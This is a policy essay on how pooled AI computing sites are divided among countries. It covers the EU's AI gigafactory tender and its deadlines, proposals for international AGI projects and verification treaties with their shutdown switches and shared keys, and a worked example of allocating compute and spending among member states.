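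If no consortium wins a site in a country, its government owes nothing and can still buy computing time at the winning sites on the agreed terms. This probably explains why the EU has not needed anything like Japan's compensation package. A country without a site saves at least €100 million, and its researchers can use the same kind of chips in another country.

The regulation also lets governments that still want a supercomputer in their own country pay for one themselves. If it is at least as powerful as one of EuroHPC's supercomputers, EuroHPC will give it an official seal and connect it to the European network. The seal brings no EU money, but the government can publicize it.

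EuroHPC wants governments to stay out of choosing the winner, partly because EU law restricts subsidies that a state directs to particular companies. It told them not to discuss future bids with individual consortia and said they would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. It also discouraged them from reserving their money for projects confined to one country, since this would give them some control over which consortia could win.

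In practice the separation is incomplete. The Spanish government belongs to Spain's consortium, and a state development bank is steering Portugal's bid. The regulation permits public partners, so neither country is necessarily breaking a rule, but both clearly favour one bid. The participating states also sit on EuroHPC's governing board, which makes the final selection. The independent experts will therefore need to assess the bids without deferring to governments' preferences.

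### The criteria and the question of geography

The regulation's selection criteria fall into three groups. The first is technical quality, including the work plan, infrastructure, security, energy efficiency and the consortium's experience. The second is the expected effect on European AI and on the EU's technological independence. The third is whether the consortium has the money and a workable business plan. The tender also scores each project's scale and price per chip-hour. EuroHPC then ranks the bids and offers contracts in that order until the EU money runs out.

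The regulation does not list geographical balance among its criteria. Yet EuroHPC said when it launched the call that it expected the sites to be in at least seven member states. With seven projects, that means roughly one country each, although a cross-border project would count for two or more. The payment rule also encourages spreading the sites across countries, because few governments will want to match the EU's money twice.

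A ranking by merit could still put two sites in the same country near the top. The board would then have to decide how much weight to give its expectation of geographical spread. A similar preference had little effect when governments voted on where to locate the European Medicines Agency.

The regulation requires a gigafactory to be in an EU member state, so Norway and Switzerland cannot host one even though both take part in EuroHPC. A public body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site must approve any change in its ultimate ownership, any plan to move critical equipment outside the EU, and any agreement with a foreign customer that might threaten the EU's security. These rules protect members from outsiders but do very little to protect them from one another, which is reasonable in the circumstances.

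However, the outsiders will be hard to avoid. Large American cloud companies may become the main customers of a gigafactory and run their own part of its services. Open Future objects that the sites may come to depend on the companies whose dominance they are meant to reduce. The chips will also come from America, as Stan notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). If Washington restricted chip exports, it could delay all seven sites, regardless of which countries hosted them.

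### The bids and the moving deadlines

The call was supposed to close on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that by 22 October nobody had submitted a bid and the deadline had moved to 3 December. A lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of trouble, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment. The later postponements are better evidence.

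On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because governments needed time to finish their national budgets and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the deadline for large sites was also moved at the end of the month, to 30 December, so that bidders had more time to prepare.

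As of early December 2026, both lots are still open and EuroHPC has selected no winners. The Commission still expects to choose them in early 2027 and construction to begin that year. That schedule looks optimistic for the medium sites, whose bids are not due until February. EuroHPC wants the gigafactories to start operating within 18 months of selection.

Eighteen member states are taking part in the joint purchase of computing time. Spain, one of the most public bidders to host a site, wants one of the three large sites to be at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. The partners in its bid are the Spanish and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the Spanish AI firm Multiverse Computing. In August the minister responsible, Óscar López, said he was "absolutely convinced" that Spain's gigafactory would be among the first, according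 to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026).

A month later the bid was far behind schedule, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reports that the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site only in mid-November, about two weeks before the deadline then in force. The second postponement must therefore have been welcome.

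Portugal plans to bid with Sines, a port on its Atlantic coast with undersea data cables and a good supply of power. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the government has offered up to €200 million for computing time, equal to the national share for the first phase of a large site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

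### Did seven sites ease the contest?

Raising the number of sites from five to seven probably helped a little. If each site goes to a different country, 11 of the 18 contributing states will not host one, compared with 13 if there had been five sites. Cross-border projects could further reduce the number of states without a site, because a country can host a smaller part of a gigafactory whose main site is elsewhere.

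The extra sites also shifted the competition among governments towards winning a large site rather than a medium one. There are only three places for large projects, as many as in the smallest version of the original plan, and a large project can receive twice as much EU money as a medium one. A government that wins a medium site may have to explain to its voters why a neighbour got a large one, but the EU can tolerate this disappointment, which is much milder than that of getting no site.

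Requiring governments to pay may have reduced the number of contenders more than adding sites did. Supporting an expression of interest in 2025 was easy, but by the autumn of 2026 a government needed at least €100 million in its budget, and the organisers were postponing deadlines because some governments had not found the money. The original fear was that too many countries would want too few sites, but by December it was no longer certain that seven good bids would arrive.

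There is a reasonable financial argument for seven hosts. National governments pay mainly for sites on their own territory, so each additional host brings in another government's money. If the EU had chosen only three sites, it might have lost contributions from countries with no prospect of hosting. ESA's members defend *juste retour* on much the same grounds. States are allowed to help pay for a gigafactory elsewhere, but they have less reason to when they can wait and buy computing time from the winners.

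Using seven sites makes each facility smaller, at least at first. Together the sites must have at least 220,000 chips in the first phase, an average of about 31,000 each. Three sites with the same total would have about 73,000 each, almost the full size of a medium gigafactory. Germany's JUPITER already has the equivalent of about 24,000 chips, so a medium site could meet its first target with hardly any more computing power than JUPITER has now.

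At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips, more than the 300,000 to 500,000 in the original plan. The two totals may not be comparable, however, because the early announcements did not specify the type of chip. Even 100,000 H100s is no longer an impressive number for a frontier developer, since the American company xAI installed that many at one site in Memphis in 2024.

A consortium can qualify as a large project by putting 75,000 of the required 100,000 chips at its main site and 25,000 at another, in the same country or a different one. Adding the smaller site raises its maximum EU payment from €500 million to €1 billion, although the 17% limit may prevent it from collecting the full amount. The rule makes it easier to satisfy two governments with one project, but the largest site doesn't have to be bigger than a medium gigafactory. The regulation also requires fast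 networks between the sites so that they work as one facility, and these will cost money that a single-site project could spend on chips.

Consortia can build more than the minimum, and private investors may well want to. But the EU will not contribute more than the maximum for each lot, so revenue from the extra chips will have to cover their cost. If the second-phase money does not arrive and investors stay cautious, the EU could have four sites about as powerful as JUPITER and three that are less than twice as powerful.

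## Proposals for siting internationally pooled AI compute

EU members assume that none of them will seize a gigafactory, but researchers have proposed larger projects for which that assumption would be unsafe. Some researchers want states to build the most advanced AI together, and others want states to monitor one another's chips so that nobody builds it too soon. Most of the proposals give a rough number of sites but much less detail on which countries should host them.

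### Half the machines in the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, contains the most specific plan. It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note is a work in progress and its author expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to test.

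Nine countries would found the project. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but accepted the same limit would receive a share of the profits.

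Forethought took Intelsat as its model. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes Intelsat as an intergovernmental consortium that built a world satellite network, with votes that roughly followed each member's investment and use. The United States dominated it at first, and other countries gradually gained power. Intelsat offers a precedent for dividing votes but not for choosing hosts, because its satellites were in orbit, out of reach of any member's police.

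In Forethought's version, the United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that accept its limits and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States or any four other founders could block a major decision.

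The American share of the votes could also grow, because companies may buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits this requirement, perhaps by accident.

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States. Forethought thinks this would make the project more attractive to the US government. It also thinks electricity is cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in most of the other likely founding countries. Forethought gives no rule for dividing the other half. The draft treaty puts it on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries", so Canada could host all of it. If the eight other founders shared it equally, each would host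 6.25% of the total.

An even split within the project would not produce a strategic balance, because the United States also has many chips outside it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 American data centres had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The founders would have promised not to use outside chips for large training runs, but a government that had just seized the project's data centres would hardly feel bound by it.

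The draft treaty also sets no date for reaching the even split. The project could start quickly in existing American data centres, but most of the other founders would have to build theirs. Until they did, the United States would host much more than half. The American consultants of 1946 also set no date in their plan for the changeover to international control.

### Foreign shareholders in an American company

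Bostrom's proposal relies on property law more than on a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to rival governments, with holdings perhaps capped at 20% for any one country. The companies could be based anywhere, but he works through the case of a single American firm, which he calls AGI Corp. The American government would regulate the firm and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

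The main protection is that many influential people would lose money if the government broke this promise. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies taking on prominent local families as co-investors when they build in a country with unreliable courts. He admits that an AI company might be easier to nationalise than a weapons manufacturer. American weapons companies protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for their own job losses.

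Foreign shareholders would have reason to worry about this, since Iran's shares in Eurodif gave it no way to make the host deliver fuel. Bostrom therefore wants the company to put "a significant portion" of its data centres abroad, as far as security allows, and perhaps to keep copies of the model weights there too. If Washington tried to confiscate the company, it would not get these assets, and the countries hosting them could seize them in return. This is close to the strategic balance of 1946, except that a company would own the facilities instead of an international agency.

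How well dispersal protects shareholders from the main host would depend on how many of the chips were abroad, and Bostrom gives no figure. If 90% were in the United States, the threat to seize the rest would be a weak deterrent. The threat to take a copy of the weights would be stronger, because one copy is enough to run the model. But a foreign host could also take its copy without any American provocation, and every extra copy gives spies another target.

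### Switches that other countries control

Both plans would also let other governments shut down the data centres. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to "kill switches", in case the United States took full control after the project created AGI. In the switch Bostrom describes, several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The machines would shut down if too few messages arrived.

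Suppose nine foreign countries hold keys and the members want any six of them to be able to halt the machines. The data centres should then require at least four messages to keep running. If five countries stop sending, four messages still arrive and the machines run, but if a sixth stops, only three arrive and the machines shut down. In general, if *M* countries hold keys and any *k* of them should be able to force a halt, the machines must require *M* − *k* + 1 messages.

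With this design, the host cannot keep the machines running by cutting the cables, as it could if shutting them down required a command from abroad. But a cyberattack on the network could stop the whole project. The members also have to choose the threshold for a shutdown carefully. If any one country can halt the machines, a new government in that country could threaten to do so to extract concessions. If six must act together, the host can keep the machines running as long as four other members side with it.

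A more serious difficulty is that the host has the hardware, so its engineers could replace whatever part checks the messages unless that part is built into every chip and protected against tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

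Progress since then has been slow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, knew of no significant advance towards secure controls of this kind and expected the best ones to take another two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes that a state would hide its tampering because it would suffer badly if caught. A host that has openly seized a data centre no longer worries about being caught, so the members would need stronger controls than the estimate covers.

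### Keys that no country holds alone

Forethought would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that it would take six of the nine to unlock them. The standard method for this is called secret sharing. In the simplest case, any two of three people can recover a secret number. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the number, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the number. To require six people, the designer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

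Under this rule the United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine key parts. After an American seizure, the other founders could unlock the weights without the American part and run the model on their half of the machines, while the United States would have no usable model. The rule divides control of the weights as well as computing capacity, and it would protect the other founders better than dividing the sites would. American negotiators might therefore demand that nobody be able to unlock the weights without the American part, in which case a quarrel could leave both sides with idle machines.

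Encryption protects a model's stored weights much better than it protects a running model. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, and a model with paying customers would be running in many data centres at once. Some Nvidia chips have a feature meant to hide their contents even from the machine's owner, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Forethought proposes the divided keys only "if technically feasible".

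A host could also train the model again. Forethought expects the project to hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so engineers in the United States would know how to do it. If the original training took four months on all the project's chips, retraining would take about eight on half of them, or less if the government added chips from elsewhere in the country. The keys would therefore give the other founders some time, perhaps enough to respond, but not lasting security.

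### Projects without the leading powers

Abecassis and colleagues avoid the problem of an American host by proposing a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", which have good researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up with the leaders on their own. Their blueprint, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, does not name these countries. It proposes "a few core facilities", fewer than one per member, so that enough talented people work in the same place. The members could spread the chips more widely, though concentrating them would still improve performance somewhat.

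The blueprint has no rule for choosing hosts. It suggests that members could contribute computing in kind, which would favour countries that already have large machines. For example, Germany could offer time on JUPITER and would then become a host before members had discussed sites. In 1949, the Soviet delegate complained of a similar bias in a plan to match nuclear production to existing plants.

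Abecassis and colleagues want the project to use as little computing as possible in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, because a foreign provider could steal data, tamper with the model or cut off access. But a member that hosted a core facility could do the same. The blueprint relies on the members' shared interests to prevent this, which may be reasonable for close allies but is harder to judge for a group whose members nobody has named.

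Spreading the training over several countries would not solve this by itself. The blueprint cites work by the French national computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on *federated learning*, in which each centre trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Each country's data stays in that country, but in the usual version every centre has a copy of the model, so any host could keep it.

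Even if they left out the United States, the members would still depend on American chips, and they would need a lot of them. The blueprint projects that the largest computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. It proposed building partly on five European gigafactories, which were expected to be operating by 2027. That date now looks much too early.

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a European public laboratory with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. The laboratory would have no more than five sites, with fast connections between them. The report warned that governments would be tempted to give every country some of the chips, and that this would make training unacceptably inefficient because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Five equal sites would each have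 40,000 superchips, enough at the time to train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing.

Juijn and colleagues would put most of the researchers away from the data centres. Data centres need land, reliable clean power and good networks, whereas researchers want a lively city with good transport and other AI companies nearby. Governments could therefore also compete to host the research centre, which is in some ways more valuable. The proposed budget includes €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff over three years, three times the amount for electricity. A government that mainly wants well-paid jobs should seek the research centre and leave the data centres to a neighbour.

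*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the members include the EU countries, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. That could mean 33 members. With five data centres and one research centre, at least 27 of them would host nothing. Host countries could pay more, for instance by financing their own buildings.

Votes would depend partly on each country's investment. If the extra payments counted as investment, a host would gain votes as well as a data centre. ITER's members gave their host a smaller share of the votes than of the costs, which seems wiser.

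Petropoulos and colleagues recommend Switzerland for its research and central location, and they favour the same legal form as EuroHPC. Switzerland would not quite be a neutral host, because it would be a paying member with an interest in the results. If the members wanted a Swiss data centre, they could not copy the rule that keeps gigafactories inside the EU.

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels institute behind both reports, has since suggested that RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, could become the research centre if the EU designs it properly. The EU might then build the two parts of the plan through separate programmes, each with its own contest over sites.

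### Leaving the chips in each country

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to stop states from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. Their draft treaty would therefore create a coalition rather than a joint laboratory. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, and either country could veto its decisions.

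Each country would have 120 days to move its AI chips into facilities that it declares to the coalition. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any facility within 12 hours. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the coalition could make it merge some of them.

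Unlike the consultants of 1946, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspection and leave the ownership of chips and their distribution among countries unchanged. They would also make the chips easier to attack by concentrating them. According to the draft, concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if a country breaks the treaty, easier to disable. A shorter version on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book about the danger of AI, has "destroy" instead of "disable".

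The treaty would give other countries very little time to respond if a host expelled its inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the amount of training that the treaty bans. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours.

The proposal sets the limit low because crossing it is not the same as building superintelligence, which might take far longer. It accepts that keeping the chips makes a quick breakout possible, and estimates that a breakout might take a decade or more if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. It rejects dismantling them because people could then no longer use today's AI safely. This tradeoff is defensible, but it depends heavily on other countries being willing to act within days or weeks, possibly against a nuclear power.

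The treaty would also preserve the American lead in chips. The draft lets the United States and China cap the world's annual chip production but doesn't require them to even out their existing stocks. If the treaty collapsed, the United States would have more than four times as many chips as China, based on October 2025 figures. China might still accept this, since it would be further behind in an open race, but it would have good reason to ask for a limit on each country's total.

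### A data centre that rivals both trust

Rivals could keep their own chips and share only a small data centre for checking each other's claims. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible scheme in which each country keeps a record of what its chips have been doing. A verifier picks some of the records, reruns the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results. If the records are accurate and account for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little time is left for a large secret training run.

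The verifier would have to repeat only a little of the work. If a country submits 10,000 records of equal size and has falsified 1% of them, a verifier that checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The shared data centre could therefore be much smaller than the ones it checks. This method cannot detect chips that a country has hidden, so inspectors would also have to count the country's chips.

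Neither the United States nor China would want to send its code to a data centre in the other's territory, so a neutral country is a natural host. The usual fear of seizure is less serious here because the host would gain only a modest number of chips and some samples of other countries' work, while the rivals would keep their main data centres. The rivals would have more reason to fear that someone would secretly copy the samples, which could include valuable code and parts of a model. The data centre would need excellent protection against spies, and the host would need a security service that both rivals trusted.

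Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that all sides trust "a tall order", and a neutral location solves only part of the problem. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments around the world for decades while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it and could read many of the messages. Swiss neutrality helped to sell the machines. China might reasonably suspect that American chips in a Swiss data centre were also compromised, and the United States might suspect the same of Chinese chips. Buying chips at random from shops and distributors would make it harder to plant doctored ones, but would not help if every chip of that model had the same hidden weakness.

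Inspectors at each country's own sites could do some of this work instead. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready, and the later draft treaty relies heavily on it. But inspectors who can examine the chips closely may also learn the host's secrets. A neutral data centre is worth developing mainly because it might allow inspections at countries' own sites to be less intrusive.

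### How much should the strongest member host?

The proposals differ most in what they ask of the United States.

| Proposal | Members | Location of the machines | Main restraint on a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | United States and eight other founders; others may buy shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Shutdown switches and divided keys |
| Bostrom | Shareholders anywhere, in a company that is probably American | Mainly the host country, with a significant portion abroad | Property law, overseas assets and shutdown switches |
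| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized AI powers | A few core facilities in member countries | Shared interests and joint governance |
| Juijn and colleagues; Petropoulos and colleagues | EU countries and close partners | One to five data centres and a separate research centre | A board of member governments |
| Scher and colleagues | United States, China and as many others as possible | Declared facilities in each country | Inspection and the threat of disabling the chips |
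| Scher and Thiergart | Countries checking an agreement | National data centres and one that all sides trust | Inspection and repeated calculations |

Forethought argues for a large American share because the United States could otherwise build AGI alone, or let its companies do so, leaving the other countries with almost no say. A joint project would give it foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, but Forethought argues that their threats would not need to be very credible if they asked for little. The United States would find it much easier to accept most of the votes and half the compute than a ninth of each.

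The same generosity makes the project less useful to the other founders. They would join partly to stop one country from controlling AGI, yet they would pay to build half of the project on that country's territory. Abecassis and colleagues would object that this is another form of dependence. But their own alternative is weaker than it looks, because it starts with far fewer chips and has to buy more from American companies. If it fell well behind, its members would still depend on someone else's AI, even though they controlled their own machines.

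Placing half of the project's compute in the United States would not entirely defeat its purpose, because the other founders would still have a share of the profits, a say in major decisions and working data centres of their own. But the exact fraction matters less than the keys and switches for protecting them against an American seizure, because the United States has so many chips outside the project. Reducing the American share from a half to a third would help a little, though much less than reliable locks would. Nobody has yet shown that such locks would withstand a determined host.

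The founders could also negotiate different shares of votes and machines. Votes let the United States run the project while the agreement holds, but after a seizure only the machines and the keys matter. The other countries could therefore offer the United States even more of the ordinary votes if it accepts a smaller share of the sites. Forethought's proposal gives the United States the largest share of both, perhaps because Forethought doubts that it would accept less.

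Members should settle the division of sites before the project starts. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of creating AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A host would probably be most tempted to seize the machines soon after AGI arrived, when a lead of a few months might be decisive. The interim division of sites would still be in force then, and the permanent one might come too late to matter.

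## A worked allocation of AI compute sites

Dividing AI compute among host countries takes fairly simple arithmetic, but members would first need to know where they could build. They would probably measure each site by the electricity it can draw. A thousand megawatts is about the output of one nuclear power plant, and would run somewhat fewer than half a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

### Waiting for electricity

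For a commercial developer, getting power soon matters more than getting it cheaply. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment. A year's delay would cost the American data centre $543 million over its life, or about 5.5% of its value, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. Most of the loss from delay comes from selling computing time later, so governments that wanted the machines for their own researchers might count it differently, though they would still fall a year further behind private developers.

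The median wait from approval to first operation is roughly 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the time needed to get land and planning permission.

Large sites have particular trouble getting connected to the grid. The 2025 article *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports that connection requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process in the United States, though developers often open sooner by burning gas on site until they are connected. Several medium-sized sites may therefore get power faster than one large one, which suits a pool that wants to spread its machines for political reasons.

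### Spreading a training run across countries

Dispersed sites are much more useful if they can train one model together. In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model, as in federated learning, but the sites average their changes after every step. Engineers can also split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. According to *PowerScale* (2026), splitting the model requires constant, fast communication between the sites and works poorly over an ordinary long-distance network.

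Over land, dividing the data between sites can reduce training speed only slightly. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 3,072 chips in Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. The two sites ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site. However, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation, finds that even tens or hundreds of kilometres of fibre can leave chips idle for a significant part of the time. NVIDIA avoided most of this idle time by sending data while the chips were still calculating.

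Epoch AI analysed a far larger case, a 10,000-megawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Training would take at most 5% longer than at one site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction. But each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Members on the same continent could perhaps lay that much fibre along their motorways, but laying it under an ocean would be difficult.

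The sites would need a training method that requires less communication between them. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes to the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a newer version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can supply. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with this version did about as well on standard tests as models trained the usual way.

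Results across national borders are worse so far. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training at one site. They call the method "operational rather than competitive".

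Google's team found that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, so the loss at 0.6 billion parameters may overstate the loss for a large model. But 12 billion parameters is also small, and neither result shows how well a frontier model would train at sites separated by an ocean.

The newer version of DiLoCo also keeps going when a site drops out, and the site can rejoin later. A host that cut off its machines would therefore slow a shared project's training without stopping it. However, a central program has to combine the changes from every site. This program needs only ordinary processors, but its host could halt the run or tamper with the result, so members would also have to agree on its location. A neutral country would be a reasonable choice, with a spare copy elsewhere.

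Every site holds a complete copy of the model, so capping each host's share limits how much compute a host can seize but does not protect the weights.

### Export licences and local law

The US government requires a licence to export advanced American chips to China and some other countries. A member's right to host would be worth little if it could not get its chips. If four countries had agreed to host a quarter of the compute each and one failed to get a licence, the other three would each hold a third. The chips also need replacing every three to six years, according to an investment firm that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so a host that received its first delivery could still fail to get a licence for the replacements.

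The United States, the strongest host, has already tried to cap host shares through licensing, and it wrote the caps alone. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that would have let approved companies from the United States and its closest allies place up to 25% of their AI computing outside those countries, with no more than 7% in any one country. American companies would have had to keep at least half of theirs at home. The department dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

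The host's laws also matter. Copyright law may make it difficult to train advanced models in some countries, and privacy law may forbid sending certain data abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments, including close allies, may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Members can address many of these problems in a host agreement, but they need to do so before the chips arrive.

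### Exposure to attack

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. An attacker can stop a data centre without hitting the chips, by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Brookings notes that stronger buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

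The Emirates had the shortest wait for power of the ten countries in the Carnegie study, which made them the fastest place to build, but they were also one of the more dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. In their scenario for a long war, the Emirates fell from first to sixth in the ranking by returns.

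Iranian state media said the attackers chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military operations. A neutral host could face the same danger if its tenants' enemies decided that the machines were helping the other side. Spreading the machines across several sites at least limits the damage, since destroying one site leaves the rest running.

### Four members and a neutral host

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 megawatts with four members, A pays 40% of the cost, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. If they site the machines in proportion to payment, A hosts 400 megawatts, B 300, C 200 and D 100.

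Suppose B, C and D think 400 megawatts is too much for one state, and the members cap every host's share at 30%. A keeps 300 megawatts, and the other 100 go to N, a neutral country that pays nothing. If A seized its site, the others would still have 700 megawatts, more than twice A's capacity. The cap also requires at least four hosts, because three could hold only 90% of the pool.

A host below the cap can still put pressure on the other states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could give a country real influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that share off. N's tenth of the pool would give it some bargaining power of this kind, though much less than A would have.

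The members also have to divide the money. Suppose that 60% of all spending follows the sites, because it pays for local construction, electricity and staff. Members can direct the other 40%, for instance on equipment and software, to firms in any country. If total spending is 100, every 100 megawatts brings its host 6. N receives 6, which leaves 94 for the members who paid 100. Their average return coefficient, here a member's share of all spending divided by its share of the payments, is therefore 0.94. (ESA's formula would leave out N's 6, and the average would be 1.)

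If the members divided the movable work in proportion to payment, A would get 16 from the movable work and 18 from its site, a total of 34 for the 40 it paid. Its coefficient would be 0.85, while B, C and D would each have exactly 1, so A would bear the whole cost of using a neutral host.

To share that cost equally, each member should get back 94% of what it paid. For A, this is 0.94 × 40 = 37.6. Its site already brings in 18, so it needs another 19.6 in movable work, which is 49% of the 40 available. The same steps give the other members' shares.

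| Member | Pays | Hosts | Site spending | Total due (0.94 × payment) | Movable work needed | Share of movable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 300 MW | 18 | 37.6 | 19.6 | 49% |
| B | 30 | 300 MW | 18 | 28.2 | 10.2 | 25.5% |
| C | 20 | 200 MW | 12 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 17% |
| D | 10 | 100 MW | 6 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 8.5% |

Compared with a split by payment, B gives up 1.8, C 1.2 and D 0.6, and A gains all 3.6. B, C and D may complain that A's excessive share caused the problem in the first place. But they wanted the cap for their own protection, and A might refuse it if A had to bear the whole burden.

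The members could avoid the loss by giving A's excess to C and D instead of N. If C hosts 250 megawatts and D 150, all the spending stays among the members. Splitting the movable work 55, 30, 12.5 and 2.5% then gives everyone a coefficient of exactly 1. D is close to its limit, because at about 167 megawatts its site spending alone would equal its payment. The members should pay for a neutral host only if C and D cannot take the extra machines, perhaps because they have no spare electricity or because others distrust them too.

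### How much of the money can members share?

The 60/40 division is a simplification. In real data centres, IT equipment, mostly chips, accounts for about 80% of the capital cost, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Most of that money would go to a few chip companies, wherever the sites were.

Suppose instead that 20% of spending follows the sites, 70% goes to chip companies outside the group and only 10% is movable. Of the 100 that the members paid, N now receives just 2 and the members together receive 28. Their average coefficient is 0.28, and to equalize their returns, the movable work must be split 52, 24, 16 and 8%. This average is very low by ESA's standards, mainly because chips are expensive.

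If A's own firms make the chips, A receives 76 for the 40 it paid, a coefficient of 1.9, before it gets any movable work. B, C and D could then fairly claim all of the movable work, which would raise each of their coefficients to only about 0.37. If A's negotiator asked for half of that work based on the first calculation, the request would ignore most of A's income.

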